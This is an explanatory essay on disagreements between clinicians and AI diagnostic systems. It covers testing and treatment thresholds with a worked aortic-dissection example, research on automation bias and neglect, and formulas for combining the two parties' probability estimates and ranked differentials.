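An AI system's estimate may be reasonable given the record but wrong for the patient, because only the clinician has seen the patient's colour, felt the abdomen and heard the patient describe the pain. These observations are the clinician's best reason to disagree with the system, but also the hardest for anyone else to check.

*Patients’, clinicians’ and developers’ perspectives and experiences of artificial intelligence* (Baillie, Stewart-Lord and colleagues, 2025) describes interviews with 16 clinicians at two English hospitals that had tried software for reading stress echocardiograms, ultrasound scans that show how the heart copes with extra work. The software used only images and measurements, while the clinicians also considered the patient's history and watched the patient during the test. One clinician feared that the software might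 underestimate risk without this information. The clinicians recalled patients with serious coronary disease whose scans the software had rated normal or low-risk. None recalled the software finding disease that a clinician had missed.

These memories probably make the clinicians seem more accurate than they were. The hospitals acted on the clinician's reading, so a patient whose scan looked normal to the clinician but abnormal to the software might never have had the further test that would have proved the software right.

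In the chest-pain case, the clinician may have a good reason for the 1% estimate that isn't in the record. Perhaps the patient pressed on one rib and said it hurt exactly there. The clinician should add the observation "tender over one rib" to the record, but not the conclusion "doesn't look like a dissection", and have the AI system assess the case again in a fresh session. If the clinician can't name any observation behind the low estimate, they can go back to the bedside and look for one before ordering the drug.

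## When a disagreement changes the action: testing and treatment thresholds

Suppose the clinician and the AI system have checked the evidence on aortic dissection, and the clinician still puts its probability at 1% and the AI system at 5%. They need to settle this only if it is an action-relevant disagreement, meaning one that would lead them to different next steps. To find out, they need to know the probability at which the best next step changes. Physicians have had formulas for such thresholds since the 1970s.

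### Treating without a test

The simplest threshold applies when no test is available and the only choice is whether to treat. Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, two American physicians, introduced it to medicine in 1975. The benefit, B, is how much better off a person with the condition is with treatment than without it. The harm, H, is how much worse off the treatment leaves a person who doesn't have the condition. If the patient has the condition with probability p, treating is better than not treating by an average of

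p × B − (1 − p) × H

This is zero when the odds of the condition equal H / B. Turning those odds back into a probability gives

simple treatment threshold = H / (H + B)

B and H are each the difference between two outcomes. An example in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* assigns a loss of 95 to an undetected disease, 15 to a detected and treated one, and 5 to an unneeded intervention. B is 95 − 15 = 80, because treated patients still suffer, so the threshold is 5 / (80 + 5), or 5.9%.

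For the chest-pain patient, "treatment" means managing the pain as a dissection, by withholding the anticoagulant, lowering the blood pressure quickly and preparing for surgery. Not treating means giving the anticoagulant as planned. If the benefit of treatment is 50 and the harm is 5, the threshold is 5 / 55, or 9.1%. These values are invented, and only their ratio affects the threshold. Both estimates, 1% and 5%, are below it, so in a clinic without a scanner both parties would give the anticoagulant and wouldn't need to resolve their disagreement first.

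### Adding a scan

*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) adds the option of testing, which replaces the single threshold with two. If the probability of disease is below the testing threshold, the clinician should neither test nor treat. If it is above the treatment threshold, which the paper calls the "test-treatment" threshold, the clinician should treat without testing. If it is between the two, the clinician should test and use the result to decide whether to treat.

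The calculation needs three more quantities:

- Se, the sensitivity, is the share of people with the condition whom the test detects.
- Sp, the specificity, is the share of people without the condition whom the test correctly clears.
- T, the test burden, is everything the test itself costs the patient, such as pain, radiation, side effects and delay, in the same units as B and H.

Testing and then following the result is better than leaving the condition alone by an average of

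p × Se × B − (1 − p) × (1 − Sp) × H − T

People with the condition gain B if the test detects it, people without it lose H if the test is falsely positive, and everybody bears T. Tsalatsanis, Hozo and colleagues (2015), in *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making*, subtract the test's own harm in the same way. Setting this expression to zero gives the testing threshold, and setting it equal to the value of treating at once gives the treatment threshold:

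testing threshold = [(1 − Sp) × H + T] / [(1 − Sp) × H + Se × B]

treatment threshold = [Sp × H − T] / [Sp × H + (1 − Se) × B]

Suppose a CT scan of the aorta has a sensitivity of 0.98, a specificity of 0.97 and a burden of 0.8. The testing threshold is then 0.95 / 49.15, or 1.9%, and the treatment threshold is 4.05 / 5.85, or 69%. The clinician's estimate of 1% is below the testing threshold, so it supports giving the anticoagulant without a scan. The AI system's estimate of 5% is between the two thresholds, so it supports scanning first, even though the estimates differ by only four percentage points. The table shows the average value of each option compared with giving the anticoagulant as planned.

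| Probability of dissection | Anticoagulant as planned | Scan first | Treat as dissection at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | −0.46 | −4.45 |
| 5% | 0 | +1.51 | −2.25 |

Skipping the scan when the chance is really 5% is also the larger mistake. It loses 1.51, compared with 0.46 for scanning when the chance is really 1%.

With a test this accurate, the testing threshold depends mostly on the burden and is close to T / B, here 1.6%. If the scan were no burden to the patient, the threshold would drop to 0.3%, and both parties would choose to scan. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) leaves the burden out of its formulas but warns that a risky or scarce test may not be worth doing when the probability is barely above the threshold. Any figure for the burden is a rough guess, but with estimates of 1% and 5%, the two parties would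 choose different next steps for any burden between about 0.34 and 2.3.

### Agreeing on the probability and still disagreeing

Now suppose the clinician accepts the AI system's estimate of 5%, but the patient has kidney disease and the scan's dye might damage the kidneys further. The clinician and the AI system agree on how likely the damage is. The clinician thinks it would be so bad for this patient that the scan's burden is 3, while the AI system's recommendation still reflects a burden of 0.8. The clinician's testing threshold becomes 3.15 / 49.15, or 6.4%. At 5%, the clinician would still give the anticoagulant and the AI system would still recommend the scan.

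This is a disagreement over values. Asking about the pain again can resolve it only if the answer moves the probability outside the range of 1.9% to 6.4%. It would be a disagreement over facts if the AI system had never seen the kidney results, or if it and the clinician had estimated different chances of kidney damage. The clinician should rule out both possibilities first, because a missing blood result is much easier to fix than a difference in values.

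To find the source of a disagreement, the software can apply the AI system's thresholds to the clinician's probability, and the clinician's thresholds to the AI system's probability. Sometimes there are two sources. A clinician who holds both the 1% estimate and the burden of 3 would still not scan after conceding only one of them, because the AI system's 5% probability is below the clinician's 6.4% threshold, and the clinician's 1% estimate is below the AI system's 1.9% threshold.

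In *Embracing Human-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi and Jongsma criticise the common assumption that either the physician or the AI system must be right because of superior knowledge. They point out that medical decisions usually involve values and competing views of risk as well as facts. The kidney example supports this point because a better diagnostician would have no special authority on how much this patient should mind dialysis.

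### When to interrupt the clinician

The software should therefore compare each party's probability with that party's own thresholds, and interrupt the clinician only when the results call for different next steps. If the clinician put dissection at 2% and the AI system put it at 60%, both would order the scan, and stopping to discuss the gap would only delay it. The synthesis view can show an unusually large gap without an alarm if it doesn't change the next step.

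| | Same next step | Different next step |
|---|---|---|
| **Same working diagnosis** | Both suspect coronary syndrome and would give the anticoagulant. Don't interrupt. | Both suspect coronary syndrome, but one would scan the aorta first. Interrupt. |
| **Different working diagnosis** | One suspects coronary syndrome and the other embolism, and both would give an anticoagulant. Record the difference and carry on. | One suspects acid reflux and would discharge, and the other suspects coronary syndrome and would admit. Interrupt. |

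An alarm that compared only the leading diagnoses would miss the disagreement over the scan, and it would also go off when the clinician and the AI system recommended the same drug for different leading diagnoses.

The same diagnosis can lead to different plans, as with the two men with prostate cancer. Cohen, in *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds*, gives the example of a hospital patient with a sizeable mass in the upper lung. The choice between an immediate biopsy, a later one and more imaging depends partly on whether the patient tends to miss follow-up visits.

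When the diagnoses differ but the next step is the same, the disagreement may still matter later. Coronary syndrome and embolism, for example, lead to different follow-up tests, so the software should compare the two assessments again before the next risky action. It also needs to check that the next steps are the same, because "CT scan" could mean a scan of the lung arteries in one plan and of the aorta in the other.

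The rule works badly when both estimates are very close to a threshold. Estimates of 1.8% and 2.0% fall on opposite sides of 1.9%, but the scan's average value is −0.07 at 1.8% and +0.03 at 2.0%, so choosing whether to scan makes very little difference. The software could flag a disagreement only if the wrong choice would lose more than a set amount. The rule also depends on the accuracy of the probabilities, and a badly calibrated estimate of 1% can put the clinician on the wrong side of the threshold.

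The same approach works for other actions. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* uses the broader term "decision threshold" because it also covers choices such as referring a patient or telling someone they have an untreatable disease. *Determinants of referral for suspected coronary artery disease* uses thresholds to explain how health professionals decide whom to refer. In a discharge decision, the harm of acting on a wrong suspicion is an unnecessary night in hospital, and the benefit of acting on a correct one is treatment the patient would have missed at home.

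### Whose thresholds count

The formulas don't specify who chooses B, H and T. Clinicians usually choose them by default, and their thresholds can be very far from the calculated ones. De Rooij and colleagues review studies of when clinicians would start treating suspected tuberculosis. Calculated thresholds for lung tuberculosis are around 2% to 3%, but most physicians said they wouldn't treat below 20% to 50%. In Basinga and colleagues' study in Rwanda, with only 28 participants, the intuitive threshold was 52.5%. The threshold calculated from the participants' own estimates was 2.8%, or 11.9% with cost and regret included.

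Regret probably explains part of the gap. Tsalatsanis and colleagues distinguish regret over failing to treat someone who needed treatment from regret over giving treatment that did harm, and the balance between the two varies among clinicians. De Rooij and colleagues report that clinicians seem to give more weight to a death caused by unjustified treatment than to one caused by justified treatment. This is understandable, but both deaths are equally bad for the patient, so a clinician's regret seems a poor reason to withhold a scan or a drug that the patient would want.

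Clinicians adjust their treatment thresholds to the patient's condition, as they should. Boyles and colleagues, also in the review, gave clinicians written cases of patients with HIV and possible tuberculosis. For inpatients with possible tuberculosis outside the brain, the threshold for treating was 79.6% for stable patients and 3.4% for unstable ones. A hospital that set one fixed threshold per disease would ignore this difference.

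Guideline panels can set thresholds in advance, without time pressure. *Application of GRADE* describes a panel on cow's milk allergy whose members stated the probabilities at which they would stop testing or start treatment, which helped determine how accurate a test had to be. Hospitals also have a legitimate interest in where thresholds are set. In their study of emergency triage, *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) argue that no trade-off is right everywhere, because a crowded city emergency department and a remote clinic can reasonably differ. But if a hospital raises its testing threshold because it has only one scanner, the clinician should be able to see that the change was made for that reason and not for the patient's welfare.

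The patient has the strongest claim to set the threshold, because they bear the burden of the scan and the consequences of a missed dissection. *The threshold model revisited* allows either the physician or the patient to be the decision-maker, and *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* describes thresholds as varying with how clinicians and informed patients weigh risks and benefits. The method in *two dimension threshold model for medical decision making* combines the clinician's probability with how the patient values their current health. A patient whose life is already hard may have less to gain from a risky treatment.

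Few patients can put a number such as 0.8 on the burden of a scan, but the clinician can ask for a preference instead. At a 5% chance of dissection, the scan is worth having if its burden is less than about a twentieth of the benefit of treating a dissection. In about a minute, the clinician could explain that there is about a 1 in 20 chance of a tear that could kill, that a scan would probably find it, and that the dye might damage the kidneys, and then ask what the patient would prefer. If the patient is in too much pain to answer, the guideline's or hospital's threshold is a sensible default, adjusted for anything the patient has said before.

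Pozzi and Jongsma ask whether clinicians should tell patients about a disagreement with an AI system. It seems that clinicians should if the disagreement is about values, since the patient's view could settle it. In a disagreement over how much weight tearing pain deserves as evidence, the patient can describe the pain but can't be expected to choose the likelihood ratio.

### Whether AI systems have thresholds of their own

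An AI system's recommendation always implies some trade-off, even if nobody chose it. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues measured this trade-off in six recent models, each at three reasoning settings, on 1,248 versions of written triage cases. They asked each model how likely the patient was to need emergency care and, in a separate query, whether to send the patient to the emergency department. Comparing the two answers shows roughly the probability above which a model refers patients. A model that refers everyone with more than a 9% chance of needing emergency care behaves as if missing an emergency is ten times as bad as an unnecessary visit.

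When given no instructions about priorities, the models gave more weight to avoiding missed emergencies, but how much more varied widely by model and reasoning setting. A software update could therefore change a hospital's effective threshold without anyone deciding to.

Yamin and colleagues use the same idea to explain why ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer service, sent only 48% of emergencies to the emergency department in an earlier evaluation by Ramaswamy and colleagues. GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind the service, ranked the same cases well by urgency, which suggests that the service required too high a probability before referring people. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because using the model's probabilities would have caught more emergencies at the same rate of unnecessary referrals. Yamin and colleagues also couldn't test the service itself, and the 64 emergencies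 seem to be 16 variants each of just four cases.

A model's threshold can shift with details that shouldn't matter. Landon, Savage and colleagues (2025) asked six models, all since superseded, about four judgement calls in written hospital cases (*Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios*). Three models recommended restarting an anticoagulant after a bleeding ulcer and three did not. Some models changed their answer in two of five identical runs. Clinicians also vary on calls like these, and the variation among models may partly reflect this. *Large Language Models’ Clinical Decision-Making on When to Perform a Kidney Biopsy* found that older language models also tended to disagree on questions that divided nephrologists.

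The wording of a case can also affect what an AI system recommends. *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* compared chatbots with a hospital team on unruptured brain aneurysms. Gemini recommended intervention more often than the team when the case was written in the third person, but this tendency disappeared when the case appeared to be written by the patient. ChatGPT leaned towards intervention under every wording, and Claude showed no significant leaning.

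Stating a probability can change a model's threshold. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, gave four models simple diagnostic tasks in which they could diagnose a disease, rule it out or defer the decision. Some models deferred almost every time on some tasks. The models became more decisive when the researchers added a probability to the request, even if it was the model's own earlier estimate. One way to measure a threshold is to quote different probabilities and see when the model switches. Cohen, Littor and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring risk preferences in large language models using adaptive binary search*, describe an efficient way to find such switching points for risk preferences in general. However, a threshold found with quoted probabilities may not apply when the model is reading a patient's notes.

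Asking the model to state its priorities doesn't work well either. In the diagnostic tasks, the costs that models reported accounted for only 24% to 58% of their decisions, while costs inferred from their decisions accounted for 61% to 82%. The inferred costs had an advantage because the researchers fitted them to those same decisions, but a self-report that accounts for only a quarter of a model's decisions is still not much use.

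### Giving the AI system a threshold

One remedy for an unreliable default threshold is to tell the model how to weigh one error against the other. In the triage study, the GPT and DeepSeek models followed such instructions closely when they reasoned before answering. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 adjusted in the right direction but too little, especially when the instructions gave one error 100 times the weight of the other. The shortfall matters for dissection because a testing threshold of 1.9% corresponds to a ratio of about 51 to 1.

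Smaller, older models did much worse. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, tested four of them on classifying 768 women as being at high or low risk of diabetes. Raising the stated penalty for a missed case should make a model more likely to classify a woman as high risk, and raising the penalty for a false alarm should make it less likely to. This happened in only two of 12 combinations of model and wording, both with the larger models and the original wording. Under one paraphrase, a model became less likely to classify women as high risk as the penalty for missed cases rose. None of the models reasoned before answering, so the result may not apply to the systems a hospital would buy.

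Models may also acknowledge a patient's wishes without acting on them much. Basu (2026), in *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, added statements such as a preference for quality of life over length of life to two written cases, one of them about chest discomfort. All four models acknowledged the patient's values every time, but their recommendations moved by an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points on a five-point scale of aggressiveness, and not always in the direction the patient wanted. When the chest case included no stated preferences, GPT-5.2 rated its own recommendation 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated its own 2. The exact figures are not very reliable because the pilot was small and a model's rating of its own aggressiveness is a weak measure.

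It seems safer to take only the probability from the AI system and apply the threshold in ordinary software. The synthesis view could then show the AI system's probability of 5% beside the testing threshold of 1.9%, and recalculate the threshold when the clinician enters a higher burden for the kidneys. Yamin and colleagues suggest setting such a threshold from cases that local clinicians have reviewed. Like recalibration, this method corrects for consistent errors in the probabilities but needs many cases when the disease is rare.

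### The objection that nobody states these values

Clinicians rarely put numbers on benefit and harm, but they weigh one against the other anyway. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* observes that they may treat malaria when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but want near certainty before starting chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion. Each habit implies a ratio of harm to benefit. The values 50, 5 and 0.8 may look falsely precise, but writing the ratio down lets a colleague or the patient challenge it.

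The tuberculosis studies show that the objection is still partly valid. Clinicians' stated weights implied thresholds far below the ones they said they used, and nobody can tell from the formula whether the weights or the intuitive thresholds were wrong. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* notes that no agreed method exists for determining the threshold. But the comparison doesn't need precise values. The clinician only has to judge whether the scan's burden is between 0.34 and 2.3, and can use default values for the other inputs. If it clearly is, the disagreement changes the action whatever the exact figure.

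### The objection that several diseases compete at once

Pauker and Kassirer's model applies to one disease at a time. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* describes the model's simplifying assumptions: the patient either has the disease or doesn't, and the clinician either acts or doesn't. The chest-pain patient has four possible diagnoses, and the harm of withholding an anticoagulant depends on which of the other three the patient has.

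Averaging the harm over the other diagnoses can handle this. Suppose withholding the drug causes a harm of 7 for a patient with coronary syndrome or embolism and 1 for a patient with a benign cause. The clinician and the AI system both give coronary syndrome and embolism a combined probability of 65%, so the average harm for a patient without a dissection is 4.9 by the clinician's figures and 5.1 by the AI system's. The testing threshold stays at 1.9% for both. The calculation would need more care if the scan could also reveal the other diseases, or if the patient might have two of them at once.

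Deciding which disease to test for first is harder. *Pandora's Regret* (2026) ranks competing diagnoses by the probability of resolving the case per unit of diagnostic cost. If scans for embolism and dissection had the same accuracy and burden, this method would put embolism first, because the AI system rates it four times as likely. But the basic version of the model leaves out the harms of treatment, which determine the order here. The anticoagulant would help a patient with an embolism but could kill one with a dissection, so the clinician should scan the aorta first, before giving this drug.

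## How clinicians revise after seeing the AI's view, and how two estimates can be combined

The chest-pain clinician has written down a 1% probability of aortic dissection and then sees the AI system's estimate of 5%. The clinician can stay at 1%, move to 5% or choose a number in between. Because the testing threshold is 1.9%, raising the estimate by one percentage point would change the plan from giving the anticoagulant to scanning the aorta first. Researchers have studied revisions like this using written cases and stored images, so no patient's treatment depended on the answers. A formula can instead combine the two estimates, which avoids some human errors but introduces others.

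### Four outcomes of a revision

Measured against the correct diagnosis, a clinician who sees the AI's view can stay right, stay wrong, correct a mistake, or abandon a right answer. The change in average accuracy shows only the difference between the number of mistakes corrected and the number of right answers abandoned.

Suppose a clinician diagnoses 60 of 100 patients correctly before seeing the AI system's view and 65 afterwards. The clinician may have corrected five mistakes and made no new ones, or corrected 20 and abandoned 15 correct diagnoses. Overall accuracy is the same, but in the second case 15 patients would have been better off without the second opinion. If several of them had a dissection and most of the corrected mistakes were about muscle strain, the system would be doing more harm than good.

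*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested whether access to GPT-4 improved physicians' diagnostic reasoning. In late 2023, 50 US physicians worked through up to six written cases, and half of them could use GPT-4 in addition to their normal resources. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians did not record an answer before opening the chatbot, so the study does not show how often they revised their answers. GPT-4 may have changed very few answers, or changed many with the gains and losses cancelling out.

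GPT-4 is now several generations old, and the comparison favored it because the researchers had refined their instructions to it while the physicians had to write their own. Of the 25 physicians with access, 16 had never used such tools or used them less than once a month. Even so, the trial suggests that access to an accurate model isn't enough to make physicians' diagnoses accurate.

McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, did record the first answers. Twenty clinicians worked on 302 of the *New England Journal* teaching cases. Two clinicians read each case, and each wrote a differential unaided. One then revised it using search engines and medical references, while the other could also question AMIE, a Google language model adapted for diagnosis. The table counts a list as right if its first ten entries included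 the correct diagnosis. The numbers of unchanged lists are calculated from the paper's accuracy figures.

| Before and after help | With AMIE | With search only |
|---|---|---|
| Right, stayed right | 83 | 97 |
| Wrong, became right | 73 | 37 |
| Right, became wrong | 11 | 12 |
| Wrong, stayed wrong | 135 | 156 |

Clinicians made about twice as many corrections with AMIE as with search, but they dropped correct diagnoses at about the same rate, one in nine. This happened in 11 of the 94 lists that had included the correct diagnosis before clinicians used AMIE, and in 12 of 109 before they used search. Some of the correct diagnoses that clinicians drop after consulting an AI system may therefore be ones they would have dropped anyway. Without a comparison group, researchers would attribute all of these losses to the system.

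The clinicians who got AMIE started at 31.1%, compared with 36.1% for those who got search, so they had more room to improve. They finished at 51.7%, compared with 44.4% for the search group. AMIE alone reached 59.1%, so its users must have left out some correct diagnoses it could have supplied.

Most of AMIE's advantage over search was in the diagnoses below the top one. The leading diagnosis was correct in 25.2% of cases after clinicians used AMIE and 24.3% after they used search. Lists also became longer with AMIE, from a median of six entries to eight, and a longer list is more likely to include the answer. A reminder to consider dissection is valuable to the chest-pain clinician even if dissection is eighth on the list. But the study gives little reason to think AMIE was better than a search engine at helping clinicians choose the diagnosis to act on.

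### When the advice is wrong

The AMIE results combine clinicians' responses to good and bad advice. Researchers can measure automation bias directly by planting errors in the advice and counting how many clinicians accept them.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases and could consult suggestions from GPT-4o. One group got error-free suggestions, while the other got suggestions with deliberate, clinically significant errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of the physicians consulted the suggestions.

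According to the newsletter AI-Rx, physicians scored an average of 73.3% with the flawed suggestions and 84.9% with the error-free ones. Their leading diagnosis was also correct less often with flawed suggestions, by 18.3 percentage points. The flawed suggestions lowered their accuracy even though they had taken the course and were free to ignore the chatbot. Because there was no untrained group, we can't tell whether the course reduced the effect.

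Both groups in the trial had AI, one with good advice and the other with bad advice, so AI-Rx is wrong to attribute the lower score to "AI exposure". The gap includes both the help that physicians given bad advice missed and any correct answers that advice led them to abandon. Separating the two would require a third group without AI, or a record of each physician's answer before they saw the AI's advice, as in the AMIE study.

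The effect can be much larger in image reading. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists scored 50 mammograms for signs of cancer, with suggested scores that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct score 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

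Real products may be wrong less often than 12 times in 40, but that might leave a patient with an unusual condition worse off. A clinician who has seen the system correctly diagnose ten chest-pain patients has good reason to trust it and no recent practice at catching its mistakes.

An AI system's missed diagnosis may be more dangerous than a false alarm. In a mammography study by Taib and colleagues, reported in Diagnostic Imaging (2026), false AI suggestions changed how radiologists searched the image, while true ones did not. The radiologists handled false alarms fairly well. The greater worry was that they might search less thoroughly when the AI had failed to mark a cancer. If the same is true of written differentials, a clinician may assume that an AI system has ruled out dissection because it isn't on the system's list. This is another reason to use a form with a fixed row for every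 dangerous cause.

One countermeasure, showing physicians how accurate the AI is likely to be, raised their scores in a randomized trial. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training worked through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained deliberate errors in three of them. Half the physicians also saw a reminder of ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks and, for each case, a traffic light with a percentage showing how accurate the advice was likely to be. The light was based on the average rating from three language models of different families. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

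The trial can't show whether the reminder or the light produced the effect. Other models may also detect planted errors unusually easily, since the model that wrote the original advice had not made them. Models often share natural errors. All five AI systems in the Doctorina study got the leading diagnosis wrong in the same eight cases, and a light based on other models could have stayed green in some of them. Repeating the trial with mistakes that ChatGPT had really made would be worthwhile.

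### How much weight clinicians give the advice

Counting right and wrong answers doesn't work well for a clinician whose estimate moves from 1% to 2%. A common alternative is to measure how far the clinician moved towards the advice:

weight on advice = (revised estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A clinician who ignores the AI system gives it a weight of 0%, and one who adopts its estimate gives it a weight of 100%. A clinician who revises a probability from 1% to 2% when the AI's estimate is 5% gives it a weight of 25%. On the log-odds scale, where equal steps multiply the odds by equal amounts, the same revision has a weight of 43%, so a weight is hard to interpret without knowing the scale. The right weight depends on how accurate the clinician and the AI system are and on whether each has evidence that the other lacks.

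The most detailed measurements come from chest X-rays. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest analysis of the experiment with 227 radiologists that Rajpurkar described in his talk. The radiologists read X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients and estimated the probability of various abnormalities. The main analysis covers two broad kinds, cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart and central chest. Sometimes the radiologists also saw the patient's clinical history, percentages from an AI model that had only the image, or both. Most of these abnormalities have no definitive test, so the study measured accuracy as agreement with the averaged opinion of five chest specialists.

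The model alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw the model's percentages, the gap between their estimates and the model's shrank by 18.3%, so they clearly took the percentages into account. But as Rajpurkar had said, the percentages did not make them more accurate on average, whereas seeing the clinical history reduced their error by 4%.

The average was flat because gains in some cases offset losses in others. The radiologists improved when the model gave an abnormality a probability below 20%. They got worse when that probability was in the middle of the range or when they had been confident that nothing was wrong. About 48% of the radiologists did better with the model than without it.

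To explain this pattern, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a formula to the revisions:

log(revised odds) = b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's output) + d × log(own odds)

For someone who combined the information perfectly, b and d would both equal 1, and the likelihood ratio would account for what they already knew. The radiologists' b was 0.26 and their d was 0.88, so they gave the model's output far too little weight relative to their own view. The paper calls this automation neglect, the opposite of automation bias.

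Giving good advice too little weight can't by itself make anyone less accurate. The estimate still moves in the right direction, though not far enough, so any resulting change of decision is an improvement. The radiologists became less accurate because they also treated the model's output as independent of what they had already seen.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 15% of patients have some abnormality. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and estimates 40%, and the AI model analyses the same shadow and estimates 30%. The model has no evidence that the radiologist lacks, and its estimate is lower, so if anything it is a reason for the radiologist to move down. But a radiologist who compares the model's 30% with the usual 15%, and treats it as fresh evidence with the weight of 0.26, will move up to about 46%.

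Agarwal and colleagues compared three versions of the formula. The version with both mistakes fitted the data best by a wide margin, and only that version reproduced the harm from uncertain predictions. They had not preregistered this analysis, which is a reason for some caution.

For the chest-pain patient, the AI system's evidence multiplies the odds of dissection by 10.5. If the clinician gave that evidence a weight of 0.26, by raising 10.5 to the power of 0.26 and multiplying their own odds by the result, the probability would rise from 1% to 1.8%, just below the testing threshold. The clinician would have revised their estimate in the right direction but would still give the anticoagulant without a scan. This is only an illustration, because the researchers treated every estimate below 5% as 5% when fitting the formula, and nobody knows how radiologists or anyone else would revise an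 estimate of 1%.

Agarwal and colleagues argue that, unless radiologists' mistakes in combining the information can be corrected, most X-rays should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI model alone, and few should go to a radiologist who sees the model's output. They also find that many more cases would go to the assisted radiologist if radiologists combined the information correctly.

The experiment gave radiologists percentages from a 2019 model without showing what had influenced them. A table of the findings that the clinician and the AI had both used might make the second mistake less common, though nobody seems to have tested this. The other remedy is to have software combine the two estimates.

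### Combining two probabilities by formula

The simplest formula is a linear average of the clinician's probability p and the AI system's probability q, where w is the weight on the AI system:

combined probability = (1 − w) × p + w × q

With equal weights, the probability of dissection is 3.0%. A log-odds average does the same with the logarithms of the odds:

log(combined odds) = (1 − w) × log(p's odds) + w × log(q's odds)

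This gives 2.3%. Both results are above the testing threshold of 1.9%, so both support scanning the aorta before giving the drug. The linear average crosses the threshold once the AI system's weight reaches 23%, and the log-odds average once it reaches 40%. A hospital that gave the AI system a weight of 25%, a third of the clinician's, would therefore scan if it used the linear average but not if it used the log-odds average.

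In practice, the two rules differ mainly in how they treat very small probabilities. If the clinician had written 0.1% instead of 1%, the linear average would still be 2.6%, but the log-odds average would drop to 0.7%. An estimate of exactly zero makes the log-odds average zero, whatever the other estimate is. That effectively gives each party a veto, which seems bad when deciding whether to look for a deadly condition. Log-odds averages calculated separately for each condition also don't add up to 100%. For the four chest-pain diagnoses they add up to about 97%, so the software would have to scale them up.

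Another approach is to treat each assessment as separate evidence and multiply the likelihood ratios. The clinician's findings double the odds of dissection, and the AI system's multiply them by 10.5. Applying both ratios to a starting probability of 0.5% gives 9.6%, higher than either estimate.

The doubling comes from findings such as high blood pressure that both the clinician and the AI used, so the calculation counts them twice. It would be correct if the two had used entirely different findings. The error could change the treatment. In the clinic without a scanner, the threshold for managing the pain as a dissection was 9.1%, so a result of 9.6% would lead the clinician to withhold the anticoagulant even though neither the clinician nor the AI thought that was right.

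| Rule | Dissection | What it assumes about the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Linear average | 3.0% | Both used much the same findings and weighed them differently |
| Log-odds average | 2.3% | The same |
| Multiply both parties' likelihood ratios | 9.6% | They had no findings in common |
| Count each finding once | 5.0% | Somebody has listed who used which findings |

Averaging works when two assessors have the same evidence and their errors partly cancel. It is too cautious when one of them has extra evidence. Here the AI system used everything the clinician used, plus the triage line about tearing pain, so counting each finding once gives 5%, the AI system's figure. If the clinician had also found a tender rib that halved the odds, and the AI system had not been given that finding, the combined estimate would be 2.6%.

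Combining the two estimates is worthwhile only after someone has checked the disputed finding. If the patient says the pain built up slowly and felt like pressure, the probability drops to 0.6%, and 1% and 5% are both outdated, so their average is too. Averaging is more useful when the estimates still differ after the check because they give the same facts different weight.

The weights should ideally come from past cases. Agarwal and colleagues fitted an equation that predicted the specialists' verdict from the radiologist's unaided estimate and the model's percentage. Given one case with an abnormality and one without, the model alone gave the abnormal case the higher probability 85% of the time, and the fitted combination did so 88% of the time. The gain was modest, but the radiologists had gained nothing when they combined the estimates themselves. A hospital could fit a similar equation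 from sealed assessments and later diagnoses, although collecting enough cases of a condition as rare as dissection might take years.

No choice of weights will fix an error that both estimates share, as when clinicians and GPT-4 gave nearly identical overestimates after a positive stress test.

Agarwal and colleagues also mention that people may report their beliefs strategically if they know a machine will combine them with its own estimates. A clinician determined to avoid the scan could do so under the log-odds rule by writing 0.1% for dissection. Honest reporting is easier to encourage if the clinician makes the final decision and so has no need to outweigh the software's estimate.

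### Merging ranked lists

Clinicians usually write a ranked list without probabilities, and a formula can merge such lists too. Zöller and colleagues did this in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, using 40,762 differentials from physicians on 2,133 written cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where physicians practise on cases. Five language models of the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, each listed five diagnoses for every case.

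Software first matched the diagnoses using SNOMED CT codes. Each diagnosis then scored 1 for first place on a list, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. The researchers multiplied each score by a weight for whoever had written the list, then added up each diagnosis's scores. Suppose a clinician lists acid reflux, coronary syndrome and embolism, while an AI system lists coronary syndrome, embolism and dissection. With equal weights, the merged list would be coronary syndrome, acid reflux, embolism and dissection, in that order.

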